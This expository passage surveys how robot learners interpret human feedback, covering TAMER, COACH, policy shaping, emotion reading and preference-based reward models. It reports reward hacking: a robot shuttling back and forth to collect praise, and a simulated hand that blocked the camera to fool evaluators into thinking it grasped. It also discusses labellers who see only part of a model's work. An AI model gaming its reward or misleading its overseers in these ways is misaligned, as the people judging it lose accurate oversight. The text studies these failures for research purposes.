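The experiments with the flower garden also show that feedback depends on the learner's progress. In one, 41 people trained a dog whose programmed behaviour improved and then stayed perfect for seven days. People gave about 0.05 less praise each day for the correct steps before the house, but on the day after those seven, praise was still around 0.4, a little below the point on the scale marked "praise". It shouldn't have fallen if people only cared about correctness, and it should have been close to zero by then if they only praised improvement.

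### Four ways to interpret a number

A learning program needs a fixed rule for using feedback. The table shows four such rules in their simplest forms. In all four, f is the feedback and α is the learning rate. H is the predicted feedback, C is the probability that the person judges an action correctly, and π is the program's probability of choosing the action it took.

| Interpretation | Rule for updating the action that received feedback |
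|---|---|
| Reward to be summed (Q-learning) | new Q = Q + α × (f + γ × best next Q − Q) |
| Label to be predicted (TAMER) | new H = H + α × (f − H) |
| Evidence about the right action (policy shaping) | new odds = old odds × C / (1 − C) after praise, or × (1 − C) / C after scolding |
| Advantage (COACH) | new preference = old preference + α × f × (1 − π) |

#### Reward to be summed

Suppose a robot is three steps from its goal, and its owner gives +10 for each step forward and −4 for each step back. With γ = 0.95, walking straight to the goal is worth

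10 + 0.95 × 10 + 0.95² × 10 = 28.5

A step forward followed by a step back is worth 10 − 0.95 × 4 = 6.2. If the robot shuttles like this for ever, each pair of steps is worth 0.95² = 0.9025 times the pair before it, so the total is

6.2 / (1 − 0.9025) = 63.6

A program that maximises the sum will therefore never finish, even though the owner has praised every correct step and scolded every wrong one. This is reward hacking, and it can happen even when the program interprets every signal and its timing correctly.

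Harsher scolding can remove the cycle, but in this example the penalty for a step back has to exceed about 8.5. With a penalty of 8, the robot still does best by walking to within one step of the goal and moving back and forth there.

Engineers who write the extra rewards themselves can avoid cycles by giving each situation a fixed number, called its potential, and setting the reward for a step to γ × (potential after the step) − (potential before it). With γ = 0.95, if the potential is 0 at the start and 10 one step further on, the step forward earns 0.95 × 10 − 0 = 9.5 and the step back earns 0 − 10 = −10. The round trip is worth 9.5 − 0.95 × 10 = 0. According to Bahrpeyma, adding rewards of this form to a task's own reward leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the potential stays fixed. A person reacting naturally is unlikely to do this arithmetic, and the dog studies show that people's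 standards don't stay fixed.

Another remedy is to make the program give less weight to future rewards. With the discount factor of 0.75 that Sophie used, walking to the goal is worth 23.1 in this example and shuttling from the start is worth only 16, so the program no longer gets stuck in the cycle. This may be part of why Sophie could learn from ordinary people. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* reports that nearly all earlier systems of this kind also discounted the future heavily.

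In *Social is special* (2017), Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues point out another weakness of treating praise as a reward to collect. A student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences may go on writing them long after the mentor has stopped reading, whereas a program that only collects praise would lower its estimate of their value once the praise stopped. If missing feedback counts as 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and no other reward follows, an action's estimated value (Q) falls from 1 to 0.35 after ten repetitions without praise. Ho and colleagues argue that a learner should instead treat feedback as information about an action's value, which includes its later consequences.

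#### Label to be predicted

TAMER treats a person's feedback on an action as a judgment that already accounts for where the action leads, so the program doesn't need to add up future feedback. It learns to predict the feedback for each action in each situation, then chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

In the shuttling example, the program predicts +10 for a step forward and −4 for a step back, so it goes forward every time and reaches the goal. However, the person has to show which action is correct in each situation, instead of just rewarding the robot when it arrives. TAMER would also get stuck if trained by the people who praised any step on the path, because it would predict the same reward for going forward and going back.

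A more general problem arises if people praise improvement over the robot's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions have long-run values of 1, 2 and 3, and the robot usually picks the worst. The person then gives the middle action +1 and the best one +2. TAMER chooses the best action, but as this becomes a habit, the praise for it shrinks towards 0. The praise TAMER predicts for the best action eventually drops below the +1 it still predicts for the middle one, so the robot switches to the middle action. The person then has to scold the robot to get it to return to the best action.

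#### Evidence about the right action

A program can also treat praise as a clue to what the person wants. MacGlashan and colleagues describe two algorithms of this kind: SABL, which can also learn from silence, and Policy Shaping, by Griffith and colleagues. The evidence-based learners in the flower garden worked on the same principle. One of them considered 2,592 possible target behaviours and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each:

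probability of a target, given the feedback ∝ prior probability × probability of that feedback if this were the target

For a single action, this reduces to the rule in the table. If a person judges correctly 80% of the time, each praise multiplies the odds that the action is right by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the odds start even, one praise raises the probability to 80%, two raise it to 94% and three raise it to 98%. A scolding divides the odds by 4, so one mistaken scolding cancels one praise.

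Treating feedback as evidence about whether an action is correct avoids reward cycles, because the learner isn't trying to accumulate praise. Going back and forth doesn't make the backward step any more likely to be correct. Weaker praise also does no harm, since it still counts in the action's favour.

But the rule assumes that an action is either right or wrong and that the person's verdict on it doesn't change, apart from random mistakes. After three praises for a mediocre improvement, the program assigns a 98% probability to the action being right. If the person later scolds the same action, the program treats the scolding as conflicting evidence, because it cannot represent the possibility that the person was right both times. It then takes three scoldings to bring the probability back to 50%.

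#### Advantage

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is based on a standard reinforcement learning design in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. In COACH, a person replaces the critic. The program treats the person's feedback as the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the robot would usually do.

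This explains why the same action can deserve praise or criticism, depending on what the robot usually does. With the action values of 1, 2 and 3, if the robot almost always picks the worst action, its usual behaviour is worth about 1, so the middle action has an advantage of about 2 − 1 = +1. If it almost always picks the best, the middle action's advantage is about 2 − 3 = −1. The detour in MacGlashan and colleagues' dog study corresponds to the middle action.

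| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the detour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +1 | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −1 | −10.8 | −18 |

The advantage explains the change of sign between the bad and the good dog, which a fixed label can't. It fits the alright dog poorly, because an action the dog always takes should get about 0. People may have been comparing the alright dog's route with the shortest one, not with what the dog usually did. Some models of preference comparisons use a similar standard, regret, which measures how far a choice falls short of the best one. People may also have become stricter because the dog had ignored their earlier scoldings. The means for the good and alright dogs didn't differ significantly, so the order of the last two rows may be due to chance.

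The update rule adjusts preferences, which are numbers that the program turns into probabilities. Suppose the robot chooses between two actions with equal probability, α is 1 and the person gives +1 for the action it took. The preference for that action rises by 0.5 and the other falls by 0.5, so the probability of repeating the action rises from 50% to 73%. If the robot already chose the action 90% of the time, the same praise raises the probability only to 92%. Feedback of 0 changes nothing, so a person can gradually stop praising a good habit without weakening it, and the robot needs no separate switch between training and ordinary use.

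### Tests on two robots

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* describes how its first author used TAMER to teach the robot Nexi five ways of moving relative to an object he carried. Nexi could turn left, turn right, drive forward or stay still, and its software chose among these using only the object's distance and direction.

| Behaviour | What Nexi had to learn | Active training time |
|---|---|---|
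| Go to | Face the object, drive up to it and stop just in front | 27.3 minutes |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 minutes |
| Look away | Turn until it faces the other way | 5.9 minutes |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is close in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 minutes |
| Magnetic control | Move as if the object repels it from behind | 7.3 minutes |

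The software stored each action with the position of the object and the feedback the action had received. To predict the feedback for turning left in a new position, for example, it averaged the feedback for left turns in the most similar positions. If those positions weren't very similar to the new one, it moved the average towards 0, which kept one or two early punishments from stopping the robot from using an action altogether.

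"Go to" took longest partly because the trainer taught it first. By the time he taught the other behaviours, he had more practice and a better strategy, and the alarm for a lost object was in place. The test shows that the same program can learn quite different behaviours when only the person's feedback and the movement of the object change. It doesn't show how long an inexperienced person would need.

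MacGlashan and colleagues compared TAMER and COACH on the TurtleBot, which used a camera to detect a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. With COACH, a trainer taught it five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including following the ball, backing away from it when it was close, and driving back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that combined skills, including the lesson that used the ball as a lure.

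TAMER also tended to forget what it had learned when the trainer moved on to something new. In the back-and-forth task, the robot learned to approach the ball and then learned to approach the cylinder. By then it had partly forgotten the first skill, and it drifted off course on its way to the ball.

To find the cause, the researchers built a simpler case. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They first taught it to stay by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, and the program added these presses up to a large value. They then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove forward.

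For example, suppose TAMER predicts 5 for staying and 3.5 for moving forward. The person praises staying with a single press, which is worth 1. With α = 0.5, the prediction for staying falls to 5 + 0.5 × (1 − 5) = 3, so moving forward now has the higher prediction. The person meant "yes, that's right again", but the program treated the press as evidence that staying is worth less than predicted. In COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

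The comparison supports the argument about how to interpret praise, but it isn't a neutral test of the two algorithms. The trainer, one of COACH's designers, deliberately varied the strength of his praise and reduced it as the robot improved. COACH was built to use feedback that changes in these ways, and TAMER can't accommodate it. TAMER would work better with someone who always gave the same praise for the same action. Neither robot test involved an untrained person.

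### What COACH assumes about the trainer

COACH comes with a mathematical guarantee that it will reach a policy that no small change can improve. The guarantee depends on the average feedback for an action having the form

average feedback = Q(s, a) − v(s)

Here v(s) can be any number that is the same for every action in the situation. If v(s) is the value of the robot's usual behaviour, the feedback is the advantage, but people don't have to use that exact standard.

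People praise more than they scold, so it matters whether an algorithm can learn from ratings that are all positive. Suppose a robot is equally likely to chirp or stay silent, and an encouraging owner gives +1 for chirping and +3 for silence. Each +1 makes chirping more likely, but each +3 does three times as much to encourage silence, so over many attempts the robot learns to stay silent. Subtracting 2 from both ratings, to give −1 and +1, would not change the average result. But a program that sums rewards could learn from such an owner to prolong any task, because every additional step earns praise.

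The cancellation holds only on average, and when the robot has a strong habit, the average can take many responses to emerge. Suppose the robot chirps 90% of the time and the owner gives +0.4 for chirping and +0.6 for silence. Nine out of ten responses then strengthen the chirping. The rare praise for silence has a larger effect, just enough to move the robot towards silence in the long run, but in a short session the robot may hardly try silence at all.

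The TurtleBot used a faster variant that changes the preference for an action directly, without the factor (1 − π). With the same owner, the preference for chirping would rise by an average of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 per step and the preference for silence by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the variant would reinforce the habit. It works well when the trainer stops praising what the robot already does, as the researcher did, but people in the flower garden were still praising the dog after seven perfect days.

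To give feedback that depends on the robot's usual behaviour, people also have to know what that behaviour is, and they can judge it only from what they see. In one of the flower-garden experiments, Ho and colleagues asked people after each day how good the dog was and how much it had improved. The ratings of ability were close to the dog's true ability, with an average correlation of 0.95, but the ratings of improvement were much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44. A TurtleBot's behaviour is probably harder to judge, because it makes about 30 decisions a second from image data that the trainer can't see, while the dog took at most six visible steps a day.

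The formula also contains Q, so people have to consider what an action leads to. The owner from the first section who enjoys a chirp and strokes the robot for it is responding to the immediate reward of 1. Silence would have led to a game, which is worth more, but an owner who reacts in the moment may never consider this. COACH and the other three rules would then reinforce chirping, because none of them can infer a consequence that the person's feedback leaves out.

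Subtracting a number from the feedback also doesn't correct for messages about something other than the previous action. People praised the empty bowl on Sophie's shelf to guide the next action. COACH would have used that praise to strengthen the previous one, even if that was turning away from the oven with the tray still in hand. Thomaz and colleagues proposed separating the two kinds of message. In the next version of the game, people could left-click to give feedback and right-click to direct Sophie's attention to an object. If they right-clicked an object before Sophie acted, the revised algorithm would try to choose an action involving it.

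## Why one reaction fits several explanations

The four learning rules in the previous section differ in how they interpret praise, but they all assume that the person was praising the robot, which is often uncertain too. The pet robot's owner may stroke it after a chirp because they like the chirp, but their mood, habits, culture and expectations also affect whether they stroke it. The software records only the chirp and the stroke, so it has to infer the rest, and several combinations of wants and moods can produce the same stroke.

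In *Robot Learning from Feedback*, Broekens separates the form of a signal from its intention, and adds that a robot has to work out whether the signal was meant for it. One of the examples is a museum guide robot that learned from the number of people present. People may gather because they enjoy the guide, because a school bus has arrived or because it has started to rain.

### One stroke, two conclusions

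Bayes' rule shows how much a stroke should change the robot's estimate. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that its owner likes the chirp, and that an owner who likes it strokes the robot after 60% of chirps. Some owners who don't care about chirps will stroke the robot anyway, so the robot also needs an assumption about how often they do. If that chance is q, then after one stroke

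probability that the owner likes the chirp = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × q)

The probability rises to only 0.55 if q is 0.5, but to 0.86 if q is 0.1. The stroke is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from q, which is part of the observation model.

More strokes don't necessarily correct a bad assumption. Suppose the owner doesn't care about chirps but strokes the robot after half of them out of habit. Each stroke multiplies the odds that the owner likes the chirp by 0.6 / q, and each chirp without a stroke multiplies them by 0.4 / (1 − q).

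| Assumed q | Probability after one stroke | Probability after ten chirps and five strokes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 (wrong) | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The second robot becomes almost certain of something false. It couldn't detect the error from these ten chirps, because it predicts about five strokes in ten from an owner who likes chirping.

Moods make the model more complicated, because they change from one evening to the next. The robot then has to average over the states the person might be in:

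P(want, given the reaction) ∝ P(want) × sum over states of [P(state) × P(reaction, given the behaviour, the want and the state)]

For example, suppose the owner snaps "no" after a chirp. The table gives the chance of this for each combination of want and mood.

| | Rested | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the chirp | 5% | 50% |
| Dislikes the chirp | 40% | 70% |

If liking and disliking are initially equally probable and the owner is tired on 30% of evenings, the "no" raises the probability of dislike to 0.73. The probability rises to 0.89 if the owner is known to be rested, but only to 0.58 if the owner is known to be tired. Paro needs the same kind of adjustment for patients with dementia, because their blows are weaker evidence about its behaviour.

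People's expectations also affect how they react. After the dance lesson described earlier, four of the 11 people told Hayes and colleagues that their own teaching was partly to blame for the robot's failures, for example because they had skipped a move. A frown from one of them may have been about their own demonstration. The researchers also suspect that some people found the first mistake funny and were annoyed only when the robot made another, so the same person could smile at one mistake and frown at the next.

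### Feedback as a choice between options

Every kind of feedback seems to need its own observation model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a common recipe. They treat feedback as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes roughly according to what they want the robot to do. A designer has to specify the set of options and a "grounding", a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. The grounding is necessary because the reward function assigns numbers to what the robot does, and a sentence or a button press has no reward of its own. The model is then

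P(option) = exp(β × reward of the behaviour it stands for) / sum of the same expression over all options

β describes how closely the person's choices follow the rewards. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the best option. With two options and β = 1, the choice rule is the Bradley-Terry formula used for preference comparisons.

The recipe can extract information from acts that few people would call feedback. Suppose a robot is carrying a drink past a vase and its owner switches it off, so it stays where it is. If the owner had done nothing, it would have carried on. Staying put has a reward of 0. Carrying on has a reward of −2 if the owner treasures the vase and +1 if they don't. With β = 1, the owner switches the robot off with probability 0.88 if they treasure the vase and 0.27 if they don't. If the two cases were equally probable beforehand, the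 robot should assign a probability of 0.77 to the owner treasuring the vase.

That answer depends on which options the owner had. If the owner was standing next to the robot, they could also have pushed it around the vase, for a reward of +1 whether or not the vase was precious. The chance of switching it off is then 0.26 if the vase is precious and 0.16 if it isn't, and the probability that the vase is precious rises only to 0.63. If the owner was across the room with a remote control, they couldn't have pushed the robot, and 0.77 is right. The robot therefore needs information about what else the owner could have done.

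Sometimes it is fairly clear what else the person could have said. Jeon and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still all day obeys it literally, but a person who wanted that would have told the robot to stay put. When a person punishes the robot, Jeon and colleagues assume that the person preferred the behaviour they had expected to what the robot did. This fits the finding that people judge a dog's step by what the dog did before, but it requires the robot to know what the person expected.

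When a person strokes a robot or sighs at it, nobody knows the set of options they were choosing from. A person who sighs when they could have said nothing may be complaining. If the alternative was switching the robot off, the sigh is a mild complaint and the behaviour is probably tolerable. A designer can assume either set of options, but a recording of the sigh won't show which is right. It is also unclear which robot behaviour a sigh stands for. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an implicit set of options is "risky" because the robot may get it wrong, and that their framework won't apply to every kind of feedback.

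A wince may not be a choice, even an approximate one. For reactions like this, a designer would do better to measure how often people wince when they are displeased and when they aren't. Psychologists have tried to collect such rates for emotions.

### The dispute over reading faces

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for the common belief that facial expressions show particular emotions, such as a scowl showing anger or a smile showing happiness. It examines whether these expressions are reliable and specific signs of emotion. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific one if people who aren't angry rarely do.

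Reliability was weak. The review cites a statistical summary of 76 studies, with 4,487 participants, on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% for individual emotions. Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often the same face appears without the emotion.

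That missing rate plays the same role as q in the example of the stroke. Suppose a person is angry 10% of the time and scowls in 22% of those moments. If they also scowl in 2% of other moments, a scowl raises the probability of anger from 10% to 55%. If they scowl in 22% of other moments too, perhaps because they scowl when they concentrate, the probability stays at 10%. An expression classifier could recognise scowls perfectly and still have this problem.

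Some of the best-known signs of emotion depend heavily on whether other people are around. A smile that raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes is supposed to show real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of people who had just won judo matches. In the first, only eight of 55 winners smiled this way, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. Across the two studies, interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the winners' reported happiness did. A robot's owner may likewise smile more when there are guests, whatever the robot is doing.

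Ordinary people in laboratories may not be very expressive, but professional actors, whose job is to make emotions visible, also vary in how they show the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) examines 604 photographs of actors, each responding to a detailed scenario, such as a biker watching a Porsche back into his Harley. One group of participants rated the emotions in the written scenarios, and three experts coded the actors' facial movements. Of 13 emotions, the actors showed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Judgements of the faces also changed when participants could read the scenario. The actors were posing for a camera, so the photographs don't show how they would react to a real robot.

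The meaning of a reaction also varies by culture. Barrett and colleagues mention that a quick raise of the eyebrows means "yes" among Samoans, while people in Japan consider it an impolite greeting between adults. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence that the Hadza of northern Tanzania read emotions from faces in a universal way. If people from one culture label the training videos for an expression classifier, it may misread people from other cultures.

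Other researchers find more order in faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan, describes 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. The two sets of results can be reconciled, because a pattern can be clear across thousands of videos and still reveal little about one person's face on one occasion. Researchers who believe in typical expressions for each emotion also accept that people suppress or modify them, and a robot can't see a suppressed scowl whichever theory is right.

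Barrett and colleagues conclude that the meaning of facial movements varies more with context than people commonly assume, not that the movements are meaningless. This leaves room for a mapping that researchers train in one setting and use in a similar one. EMPATHIC worked this way, with a network that estimated rewards directly without first naming an emotion. Such a mapping can use weak evidence if the rates of each reaction are known. Suppose a viewer frowns after 22% of bad events and 10% of good ones, and each reaction is independent of the others. Starting from even odds, the system would need reactions to around 50 events of one kind to reach a 95% probability that they were bad. But this works only if the viewer keeps frowning at those rates, and a change of room, company or task could alter them.

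### Wants the robot cannot represent

The right explanation may also be missing from those the robot was programmed to consider. Suppose the pet robot's motors warm its fur, and its owner strokes it on cold evenings to warm their hands. If the software considers only "likes the chirp" and "doesn't care about the chirp", more strokes may make it confident in one of the two, even though neither explains the strokes.

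In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with a robot arm. The hypothesis space is the set of human preferences that the robot can represent. In one experiment, it contained 19 combinations of weights on three features: the efficiency of a movement, its distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. The robot therefore couldn't represent a person's preference that the arm stay away from their body.

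Bobu and colleagues estimate β along with the weights. Suppose a certain set of weights gives one of four possible paths a reward of 0 and the others −1. If the person demonstrates the best path, the choice formula gives that choice a probability of 0.87 with β = 3, compared with 0.25 with β = 0. If they demonstrate one of the other paths, the probability is only 0.04 with β = 3 but still 0.25 with β = 0. A low β therefore best explains a demonstration that looks poor under every available set of weights. Bobu and colleagues treat a low β as a sign that none of these weights explain what the person is doing, and they then keep the robot from drawing a firm conclusion.

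Twelve people showed a robot how to move a cup of coffee. When they were avoiding the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. When they were keeping the cup away from their own body, its confidence was appropriately low for all 19 combinations. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the person was trying to avoid the laptop.

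#### Pushes that the robot can't explain

For pushes, the method has to work while the arm is moving, so Bobu and colleagues use a quicker estimate:

β = constant / (effort of the actual push − least effort that would have changed the features in the same way)

If someone wants the cup lower and pushes straight down, almost all of their effort goes into lowering it. Suppose the push took 10 units of effort and the most efficient push would have taken 9, a difference of 1. If they instead spend 10 units turning the cup upright and happen to lower it slightly, lowering it that much might have needed only 2. The difference is then 8, and β is one eighth as large.

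The arm uses β to estimate the probability that the push concerned something it can represent. It then multiplies the usual change in its weights by a probability based on that estimate. In the earlier example, a push lowered the cup and changed the weight on height by −0.2. If this second probability is only 0.1 because the person was probably doing something else, the weight changes by −0.02 instead.

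Bobu and colleagues tested this with another 12 people, who corrected either the cup's height or its angle. When the robot had a feature for what they were correcting, the new method did about as well as one that learned fully from every push. When it had no such feature, the new method ended up significantly closer to the desired movement than the other method did. In a survey, participants also reported less unwanted learning, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because low confidence only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, and it still has no feature for what the person wanted.

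The method also depends on calibration. The researchers had to tell people what to correct when collecting their pushes, so that they knew which pushes the robot could explain. And β doesn't show whether the person wants something the robot has no feature for or the robot's model of the person is wrong. An erratic push may come from someone who cares about the angle of the cup or from someone who is tired. The robot should learn less from the push in either case, but it needs a new feature only in the first. A larger hypothesis space wouldn't necessarily help, because it makes it easier to find a wrong explanation that fits. Bobu and colleagues think that only more varied input from the person can show that such an explanation is wrong.

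### Calibrating to one person

The pet robot could measure q instead of guessing it. If it sometimes stays silent at random and counts how often the owner strokes it anyway, it can separate a liking for chirps from a habit of stroking. But small differences take a long time to detect. With 25 chirps and 25 silences, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the two stroking rates by about 14 percentage points. To distinguish 60% from 50% with reasonable confidence, the robot would need about 200 of each, and the owner might come to like chirping more or less in the meantime.

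There is good evidence that people differ enough for calibration to be worthwhile. Touch classifiers have generally done better on people whose touches were in the training data, and EMPATHIC's mapping did badly on some faces. Hayes and colleagues found it fairly easy to anticipate the answers of their most expressive participant, but very difficult for the three who barely moved. Calibration could show that the first person's frowns are informative, but for the other three it would mainly show that there is little to learn from their faces. None of these experiments compared how well a robot learns with a personal mapping and with a general one, so the effect of calibration on learning remains uncertain.

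A personal mapping can also stop working when the situation changes. In the iCub study, Ren and colleagues found that people touched the robot's arm differently when they could touch the robot anywhere than when they could touch only its arm. A robot calibrated in one of these conditions could misread the same person in the other. Participants also reported feeling closer to the robot afterwards, and about 30% said their perceived relationship with it had changed. A few calibration sessions may therefore change the habits they are meant to measure.

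### Combining signals

Adding a second signal works well when the two signals fail for different reasons. For example, a noisy room interferes with a microphone but not a pressure sensor. Speech and gesture together worked better than either alone in the table-cleaning simulation. But on the Pepper robot, adding sound to pressure readings improved gesture recognition much more than emotion recognition, so another sensor may help more to identify what the person did than what they felt.

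Several signals may also share a cause. Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, assuming that they are independent once the reward is known. A bad mood violates this assumption because it can make several negative reactions more likely at once. Suppose the owner snaps "no", frowns and slaps the robot, and each reaction has the probabilities given in the earlier table for rested and tired owners. If the robot treats the reactions as independent, the probability that the owner dislikes the chirp rises to 0.95. If it accounts for the possibility that tiredness explains all three, the probability is 0.80.

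Measuring the body directly doesn't remove this difficulty. Barrett and colleagues point out that the skin's electrical conductance, which increases with sweating, can rise, fall or stay the same during anger. Information about the situation could be more useful than a second measurement of the person. The written scenario provided such information in the actor study, and a clock showing that it is nearly midnight might do so for the pet robot.

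### Asking the person

The robot could also ask, "Did you like that chirp?" Suppose the owner's answer is right 90% of the time. A "yes" then raises the probability that the owner liked the chirp from 0.5 to 0.9. If owners who don't care about the chirp stroke the robot half the time anyway, the robot would need 12 strokes in a row to reach the same probability.

A robot can also choose its questions. Jeon and colleagues propose picking the kind of feedback with the highest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in the robot's uncertainty. For the pet robot, asking about the chirp has an expected gain of 0.53 bits, compared with 0.007 bits for waiting to see whether the owner strokes it. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, asking for demonstrations was best at first, when the robot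 knew little, and asking for comparisons was best later. A designer can also subtract a penalty for the person's time from the expected gain.

That burden can be considerable. Three of the people who had to answer the dancing robot after every attempt told the researcher that they were frustrated at some point. Some paid less attention after the robot had made a mistake. Two picked up something else to look at while it was dancing, and a person who looks away can't give a well-informed answer. They may have been reacting more to the mistakes and the repetition than to the questions, since one participant complained of losing focus while the robot repeated parts it had already learned.

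A robot also needs an observation model for people's answers. Hayes and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes ignored a mistake to move on. The participant who frowned and sighed before approving a dance might have been sincere, or might only have wanted to continue. A robot that accepts every answer as true would store the approval as praise in both cases.

More specific questions may help. After three "negative" answers in a row, the dancing robot named each movement it had detected, and participants said this made the lesson less confusing. They could then see whether the robot had detected their movements correctly. But a robot can only ask about things it can represent. An owner who strokes the robot to warm their hands can truthfully answer that they don't care about the chirp, but that answer won't reveal why they keep stroking it.

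## Reward models trained on comparisons: what they avoid and what they keep

When the pet robot asks whether its owner liked a chirp, the owner has to decide how good a chirp must be to deserve a "yes". In preference training, people make an easier judgement, which is to say which of two options is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes using this method to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, before it became common for language models. Contractors watched two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and usually answered within three to five seconds. They could choose either clip, mark the two as equally good or say that they couldn't compare them, in which case the program discarded the pair.

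The reward model gave each moment of a clip a number, and the program put the two clips' totals into the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate which clip a person would prefer. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots learned eight movement tasks nearly as well as from programmed rewards. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the program did better than one trained on the game's own score. In Q*bert, it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

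People judged less than 1% of what these programs did, and the reward model scored the rest. Cobot also got feedback on only a small share of its actions, but it had no reward model to score the others.

### From reaction to learning, step by step

| Step | A stroke, a smile or a "good" | A comparison of two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the signal | A sensor or classifier may misread it | A click records the choice |
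| Finding what it refers to | Software has to guess from the timing | It refers to two whole answers, but not to any sentence in them |
| Allowing for the person's standard | Praise depends on what the robot usually does | The same standard applies to both answers |
| Interpreting silence | The person may be satisfied, bored or absent | The labeller has to respond |
| Measuring strength of feeling | A long stroke or a shout may indicate it | A slight and a strong preference produce the same click |
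| Allowing for the person's mood and knowledge | Both affect the reaction | Both affect the choice |

Comparisons remove the recognition problem, apart from the occasional wrong click, and most of the timing problem, but some credit assignment remains inside each clip or answer. Suppose the pet robot chirps in both clips, but wags its tail in the first and nods in the second. If the owner prefers the first clip, the chirp can't explain the choice, so the wag must be better than the nod. But if the clips have nothing in common, the choice doesn't show which part mattered. A labeller who rejects a long answer because of one false sentence doesn't mark the sentence, so the reward model has to learn from many other comparisons that false sentences are bad.

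Shorter clips make this easier but give the person less information. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative overall but less informative per frame. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same drawback when people compare complete runs of a task.

Comparisons are best at solving the problem of the drifting baseline, which led people to praise or criticise the same detour by a virtual dog. A labeller might score two answers 7 and 5 on Monday but 5 and 3 on Friday, when feeling stricter, and would still choose the same answer on both days. Christiano and colleagues said they used comparisons mainly because people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

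Comparing two answers cancels out only those changes in a labeller's judgement that affect both answers equally. If a tired labeller starts to prefer short answers, that preference still affects the comparison between a short answer and a long one.

### What a click leaves out

A single comparison doesn't record how strongly a labeller prefers an answer. Someone who finds answer A slightly clearer and someone who thinks answer B is dangerous both click on A. Repeated choices can recover some of this information. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 1 means that people choose the better answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. But this relies on people choosing less consistently when they care less. A labeller who always picks the better answer, however small the difference, would produce 100% in both cases. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*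 (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove the related result that if people choose without any inconsistency and judge by the sum of rewards, even unlimited comparisons may not identify the best behaviour.

A comparison can also lose context. The owner who strokes a pet robot is the person the robot is meant to please, but a labeller often judges an answer to someone else's question and may not know who asked it. The better answer to a question about drug doses, for example, could depend on whether a nurse or a worried parent asked.

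A comparison also doesn't record why the labeller preferred one answer. It may have won because it was accurate, polite or long, or because it agreed with the labeller. A push on a robot arm at least has a direction, which shows what the person wanted to change. Researchers have to infer the reasons behind comparisons statistically, from thousands of choices.

### Judges who see only part of what matters

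OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of Christiano and colleagues' work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators chose the clips that looked better, and the software recorded their choices correctly. The developers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

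The robot learned this trick without any intention to deceive. Clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object won more comparisons, so the reward model scored that appearance highly, and training made it more frequent. The white lines worked because the developers had noticed the trick and knew what information was missing. A labeller who reads a summary of a long contract may lack the time to check it against the contract, and no simple visual aid can fix that.

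The robot Nexi's trainer could sometimes see an object that the robot's cameras had lost. The problem is often reversed with language models, because a model may have read web pages or run programs that the person judging its answer never sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a labeller who sees only part of what happened forms a belief about the rest and compares the two options by their expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the resulting choices as if the labeller had seen everything.

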